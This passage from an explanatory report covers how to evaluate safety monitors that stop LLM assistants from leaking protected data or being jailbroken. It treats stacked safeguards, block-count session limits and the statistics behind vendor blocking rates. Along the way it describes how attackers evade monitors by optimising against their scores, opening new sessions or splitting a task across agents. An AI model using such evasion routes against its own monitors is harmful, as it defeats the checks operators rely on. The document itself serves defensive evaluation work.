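The 14.5% figure probably overstates how different the defences are. The last prompt in a successful session got past the defence at that level, so all three defences were unlikely to block it on a second try. A random sample of attacks would probably show more overlap.

Other rules fall between these extremes, such as letting a message through if only the text search flags it. Pfister and colleagues scored every possible rule by a weighted average of attacks blocked and legitimate requests allowed. With equal weights, the best rule scored 0.79, compared with 0.75 for blocking on any flag and 0.57 for requiring all three. They appear to have chosen and scored the rules on the same data, so the best rule's small advantage may not hold on new messages.

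### Testing the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks: two filters on the text of the prompt, two probes, a guard model, an added instruction, and a method that runs the model on several altered copies of the prompt. The main model they guarded was Vicuna-7B, an older open model. An automated attack succeeded on 74% of attempts with no safeguard, 3% with the guard model, and 65% to 75% with the other six safeguards.

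These six did slightly better together than the strongest one did alone, with the attack succeeding 57.3% of the time instead of 64.7%. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested did better than its stronger member.

Separate tests had suggested a larger improvement. If an attack on the combined system could succeed only on requests where separate attacks had beaten all six safeguards, its success rate would have been 47.3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between the safeguards, but random variation in the attacks probably explains much of it. The two text filters blocked none of the 100 attack prompts in a separate check, yet the predicted attack success rate against the pair was 65% and the measured rate was 72%. The prediction was too low because it counted a request as safe whenever either of two separate searches happened to fail. A company can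 underestimate attack success in the same way if it multiplies success rates from separate tests or counts only the requests on which every separate attack succeeded.

Chance and differences in difficulty between requests also make it hard to measure how much monitors' weaknesses overlap. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately, the correlations between successes against pairs of the six weaker safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, so most of the apparent overlap came from some requests being easier to jailbreak than others. An evaluator who wants to know whether two monitors share a blind spot needs to compare their correlation with the correlation between two unmonitored runs.

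The results were different when every safeguard received the same 800 attack prompts. One filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked anything. Adding a monitor that never reacts to these attacks can't improve security, however different its design.

Even the guard model had a failure rate of 19% against a second attack, up from 3% against the first. In the second attack, a language model rewrote the request after reading each reply, and it tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. LeakGauge's second probe was also less effective when the attacker knew about it.

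Combining the seven safeguards led to more refusals of harmless prompts. Tested separately, they refused 60 of 100 between them, but the full stack refused 83. The extra 23 refusals arose because some safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, and together these changes can cause refusals that no single safeguard would. Monitors that only read a message and decide whether to block it wouldn't interact like this, so Marlow could predict their joint false-positive rate by running each one on the same requests. If Marlow also changes the assistant's instructions, it has to test the assembled system.

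The study covers single-message jailbreaks on two older open models, not data extraction. We can infer little about Marlow's assistant from the study's percentages, but its reasons for testing the whole system apply to any set of monitors.

### Ending a session after several blocks

A monitor can also use the history of a session, as AdvGuard does. A simpler method is to count blocks and end the session when they reach a limit.

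In Marlow's earlier trial, the monitor blocked 90% of attempts, 6% leaked the price and 4% passed without leaking. Suppose these rates hold for every attempt. Ignoring the harmless 4%, the next event is a leak with probability 0.06 / 0.96, or 6.25%, and otherwise a block. With a limit of three blocks, the attacker's chance of ever getting the price in that session is

1 − (1 − 0.0625)³ = 17.6%

Without a limit, the chance would be 71% after 20 attempts and would keep rising.

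Pfister and colleagues tested this idea on sessions in which a player had extracted the password with a prompt that none of the three C defences blocked. They ran all the prompts from these sessions through the defences again and counted the blocks. With the combined defence, a limit of three blocks would have stopped 75% of these attacks, because most of the players had set off several blocks before they found the prompt that worked. But the players had no reason to avoid blocks, and attackers who knew about the limit would be more careful, so 75% is probably too high.

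A limit also locks out some legitimate users. If a user sends L requests and the monitor wrongly blocks each with probability f, the chance of reaching a limit of T blocks is

1 − Σ (L choose j) f^j (1 − f)^(L − j), summed over j = 0, …, T − 1

The table gives this chance for a session of 20 requests.

| False-positive rate | Limit of 1 | Limit of 2 | Limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.2% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
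| 5% | 64.2% | 26.4% | 7.5% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a limit of three would lock out almost no salespeople. At 5%, it would lock out about one in 13. The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent. Pfister and colleagues had to make the same assumption because their legitimate data consisted of single prompts. In practice, false alarms are likely to cluster. A salesperson who negotiates discounts all day might be locked out every morning, while colleagues are never flagged.

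Heavy users are at particular risk of false alarms. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which studies the separate problem of model copying, therefore tested its detector on 500 simulated legitimate sessions of 50 queries each and found no false alarms. False alarms can be more common in real conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) ran session-level detectors on about 1,000 ordinary chats. One detector flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of them, depending on the data used to set its threshold, while another flagged none. With a threshold set on a different dataset, a detector flagged all 120 chats in an earlier sample.

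Session memory can catch attacks that are invisible one message at a time. *NEXUS* (2026), a monitor for agents that use tools, records exposed data, accumulated permissions and repeated unsafe attempts. With this record, it detected the decisive step in all 95 unsafe sessions, up from none without it, and raised no false alarms in 25 legitimate sessions. However, the researchers wrote the test sessions themselves, and with only 25 legitimate ones, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 11%.

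An attacker can try to escape any of these methods by starting a new session. If Marlow's attacker could use ten sessions, the 17.6% chance per session would grow to about 86% overall. *Magnet* (2026) measured a related tactic, in which an attacker splits a harmful task into parts. The success rate was 18.7% when all the parts were in one message, 26% when they were spread over one conversation and 37.4% when each went to a new agent. Marlow can count blocks per employee because its staff log in, but a public chatbot that lets people open new accounts freely cannot reliably count them per person.

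Counting blocks also does nothing about attacks that never cause one, such as the series of ordinary price checks that reveals what Halden pays.

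## How to read a reported blocking rate

Suppose a vendor offers Marlow a monitor that "blocks 99% of unseen attacks", and the claim is true. The vendor wrote 100 attack templates in four families, kept all of them out of training, and aimed each at 20 invented price records, for a total of 2,000 attacks. The monitor missed all 20 attacks from one template and blocked the other 1,980. Without a monitor, only ten of the templates made the assistant leak, and each of those worked on every record. The missed template is one of the ten, and its family contains only one other template.

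The vendor could have reported any of these figures from the same test:

| What the vendor averages | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| All attacks | 99% |
| Attacks that would have leaked | 90% |
| The four families, weighted equally | 87.5% |
| The worst family | 50% |
| The worst template | 0% |

### Seven questions about the 99%

1. *99% of what?* Nayan and colleagues' 99.98% for AdvGuard is a share of message clusters. When Nayan and colleagues counted single attack messages mixed into legitimate traffic, recall ranged from 91.1% to 100%. That test used the same four attack families and held none of them out, so AdvGuard's score on "unseen" attacks was higher than some of its scores on familiar ones.

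2. *Counted how?* Anyone can count blocks. A claim about leaks also needs a rule for what counts as a leak, and the leak rate with no monitor.

3. *Unseen in what sense?* The vendor's templates were new to the monitor, but if the same people wrote the training attacks, the methods may not have been.

4. *At what false-positive rate?* A high AUROC does not answer this. On one guarded model, Qwen3-235B, LeakGauge had an AUROC of 0.944 with prompts and templates unseen, but it caught 87.1% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. Across the eleven models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the share caught at that rate ranged from 87.1% to 96.6%.

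5. *Against which attacker?* LeakGauge's leak recall fell to 8% when the attacker could optimise against its scores.

6. *Over how many attempts?* Rahman and Kim reworded one pretext for including a secret in five ways. With no monitor, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 52% of attempts on average, but they calculate that an attacker who tries three of the wordings would succeed about 96% of the time. Against the vendor's monitor, an attacker who works through all 100 templates is certain to get the price.

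7. *Averaged over what?* The vendor's 99% gives every attack equal weight, so a family with two templates hardly affects it.

Even with good answers to all seven, Marlow needs to know how much the figure could owe to chance.

### The exact interval

Suppose a monitor misses k of n attacks, the attacks are independent, and its true miss rate is p. Clopper and Pearson worked out an exact 95% interval for p in 1934. Its two ends are the values that satisfy

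P(X ≥ k | p_low) = 0.025

P(X ≤ k | p_high) = 0.025

where X is the number of misses in n attacks, and

P(X ≤ k | p) = Σ (n choose j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j = 0, …, k

If the true miss rate were below p_low, k or more misses would be very unlikely, and if it were above p_high, k or fewer would be very unlikely. When k is 0, p_low is 0. For 20 misses in 2,000 independent attacks, the interval runs from 0.6% to 1.5%.

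Many papers calculate the interval with a shortcut based on the normal curve, k/n ± 1.96 standard errors, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. The shortcut fails when a monitor misses nothing, because the standard error is then zero and the interval has no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data and found that with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well in small samples, rather than the exact interval, which is usually wider than necessary. For a security claim, though, an interval that is slightly too wide seems safer than one that is slightly too narrow.

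The case of no misses is simple enough to do by hand. A monitor with miss rate p blocks n independent attacks in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper 95% bound of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0.

| Independent attacks, all blocked | Upper 95% bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
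| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,600 | 0.19% |

To support a claim of "at least 99%", a vendor therefore needs about 300 independent attacks without a single miss. (For very small n, the full formula is necessary, since 3/n would give 75% for four attacks.)

### When 1,600 attacks count as 25

The 1,600 attacks in LeakGauge's strictest test on system prompts are hard to treat as independent, because they come from only about 25 templates, each aimed at 64 unseen prompts.

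Suppose a monitor blocked all 1,600 attacks in a test that used 25 templates against 64 prompts each. If the results were independent, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be 0.19%. But a monitor that recognises a template will probably block it whichever prompt the attacker is trying to extract, so after the first attack from a template, the other 63 add little information. If they add none, the test has only 25 independent results and the upper bound is 11%.

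Results from one template usually agree only partly, so the effective number lies somewhere between 25 and 1,600. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to estimate the effect with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. Let s_ic be 1 if the monitor misses attack i from template c and 0 if it blocks it, and let s̄ be the overall miss rate. Then:

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

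SE is the ordinary standard error, and the sum is over every pair of attacks that share a template. If misses are concentrated in a few templates, the products are mostly positive and the resulting standard error is larger.

In the vendor's test, the monitor missed all 20 attacks from one template and blocked every attack from the others. The ordinary standard error is 0.22 percentage points, but the clustered one is 0.99, the same as if the vendor had run 100 attacks instead of 2,000. For one miss in 100, the exact confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 0.03% to 5.4%, so the monitor's true block rate on templates like these could be below 95%.

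The effect can be large in real tests too. Miller applied the method to a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages and got a standard error 3.05 times larger. The test was therefore about as precise as one with 1,030 independent questions. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) does these calculations.

However, the formula doesn't help a vendor whose monitor blocked everything. With no misses, every term is zero, and the results don't show whether misses would have clustered. The cautious choice is then to count templates. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors give intervals that are too narrow in small samples, and that only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave reliable intervals.

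### Two published results, counted again

Rahman and Kim report that 33.3% of attempts with held-out encodings leaked, with a 95% interval of 22.7% to 45.9%. That interval is correct for 60 independent attempts, but every leak came from ROT13, one of only three encodings. To estimate how the monitor would do on another new encoding, we have only three observations, one of them a leak, and the exact 95% interval is 0.8% to 90.6%.

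Rahman and Kim warn that their pooled rates depend on the wordings they chose, and that their intervals cover only the randomness of individual attempts. They tested five rewordings of one pretext ten times each, and the leak rates for the different wordings ranged from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 45 points. The standard error of the average would be about 7 points if all 50 attempts were independent, but it is about 20 points when each wording is treated as one observation.

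AdvGuard's 99.98% blocking rate comes from about 4,000 attack clusters, roughly 1,000 from each of four families, and it missed about one cluster, from PLeak. If the clusters were independent, the miss rate would be below 0.14%. But a company worried about a fifth family wants to know whether AdvGuard would work on it at all, and the test provides only four families to judge from. If failing on a family means catching less than 90% of its clusters, AdvGuard failed on none of the four, so the upper 95% bound on the share of families that would defeat it is 53%.

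Four attack families are too few to rule out that AdvGuard fails half the time, though this doesn't show that it is likely to. Even the 53% figure holds only if the four are a random sample of the families attackers will use. But Nayan and colleagues chose published attacks that all generate many variations on a request, and no interval can correct for that selection.

### Resampling whole groups

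An evaluator who has results for each template can also estimate the uncertainty by resampling. For the vendor's test, the evaluator draws 100 templates at random from the 100, with repeats allowed, keeps all 20 attacks from each one together, and calculates the block rate. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval, which is 97% to 100% for the vendor. Drawing individual attacks instead would give about 98.5% to 99.4%, which is far too narrow.

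The groups to draw are templates for a claim about new wordings and families for a claim about new methods. Resampling is unreliable with very few groups. For Rahman and Kim's three encodings, it gives an interval of 0% to 100%, because some draws contain only ROT13 and others contain none. If a monitor missed nothing, every draw gives 100% and the interval has no width, which is the same flaw as in the normal shortcut. Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling gives intervals that are too narrow in small samples in general. In the vendor's test, for example, resampling gives a lower limit of 97%, while the exact method gives 94.6%.

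If a test covers only four attack families, reporting all four results is better. With more families, an evaluator should at least report the worst result beside the mean. The mean predicts how the monitor will do if attackers choose families in the same proportions as the test did. An attacker who has found the family the monitor blocks least often will use only that one, so the worst result is then the better forecast.

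The worst family's low block rate can be due to chance, though. If a monitor truly blocks 95% of attacks in every family and is tested on 20 families with 20 independent attacks each, there is a 79% chance that at least one family will show a block rate of 85% or less. The evaluator should therefore report the number of attacks in the worst family and retest that family with new attacks before concluding that the monitor is weak against it.

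### Rates from different papers

A blocking rate can mean little outside the test that produced it. The released version of PromptGuard 2 caught a third of the attacks in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, 35% to 97% in Nayan and colleagues' tests, and every password attack in *When Benchmarks Lie*. A buyer who compared a rival's score with only one of these results could judge PromptGuard 2 excellent or poor, depending on which result they used.

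*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Both rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. The paper's examples are jailbreaks, but the same conditions apply to leak rates and blocking rates.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The new method generated 392 replies to each harmful request and picked the most promising, while the older method got a single reply. An attack that works on 1% of independent replies would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. To see how much repetition alone achieves, they sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies set high. For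 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on this model, though with a different judge.

A blocking rate also depends on what the attack set contains. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from that second study and found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered. A set of extraction attacks could have the same defect if it included requests for text that nobody needs to protect.

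Judges can distort a comparison even when both tests use the same one. If a is the true leak rate, t the share of leaks that the judge recognises and f the share of safe replies that it mistakes for leaks, then on average

measured rate = ta + f(1 − a)

Suppose two systems both leak on 50% of attempts. On replies from one, the judge recognises 76% of leaks and wrongly flags 16% of safe replies, so the measured rate is 46%. On the other, the figures are 90% and 30%, and the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, so its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. An evaluator who has checked the judge against human labels for each system can correct the result:

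a = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

This could matter for monitors that edit replies instead of blocking them, since the edited text may be harder to judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method.

Even a perfectly measured blocking rate applies only to the conditions it was measured under. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model let through 3% of one attack and 19% of another. They conclude that the strength of safeguards depends on the attacker and the guarded model as well as on the safeguards themselves. Readers therefore can't rank LeakGauge's 96.3% against AdvGuard's 99.98%, because the attacks, guarded models and units of counting all differ.

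To choose between two monitors, Marlow should run both on the same attacks, with thresholds that give the same false-positive rate on its own traffic. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each item, which removes much of the noise caused by some items being harder than others. Suppose Marlow tries one attack from each of 200 unseen templates, and monitor A blocks 180 while monitor B blocks 170. The intervals for their blocking rates overlap (85% to 94% for A and 79% to 90% for B). But if A blocked 12 attacks that B missed and B blocked two that A missed, the evidence for A is fairly strong, because two equally good monitors would split 14 disagreements at least that unevenly only 1.3% of the time.

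### The strongest claim for each kind of evidence

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Block rate with no false-positive rate | None about usefulness, since blocking everything would score 100% |
| AUROC | Attacks usually score higher than the legitimate requests in this test |
| Random split of one attack collection | The monitor recognises familiar templates aimed at familiar kinds of data |
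| Unseen templates, fixed threshold, known false-positive rate | It blocks new wordings of similar attacks, as precisely as the number of templates allows |
| A few unseen families | It blocks those families |
| Attacks also run with no monitor | It prevents this share of leaks on this guarded model, under this definition of a leak |
| Attackers who adapt | It held up this well against attackers with this knowledge and this many attempts |
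| Complete sessions with human attackers | Sessions with similar people and incentives end in a leak about this often |
| Two monitors on the same attacks, at equal false-positive rates | One is better against attacks like these |
| Proof that replies do not depend on the protected data | No attack can extract the data through the outputs that the proof covers, if its assumptions hold |
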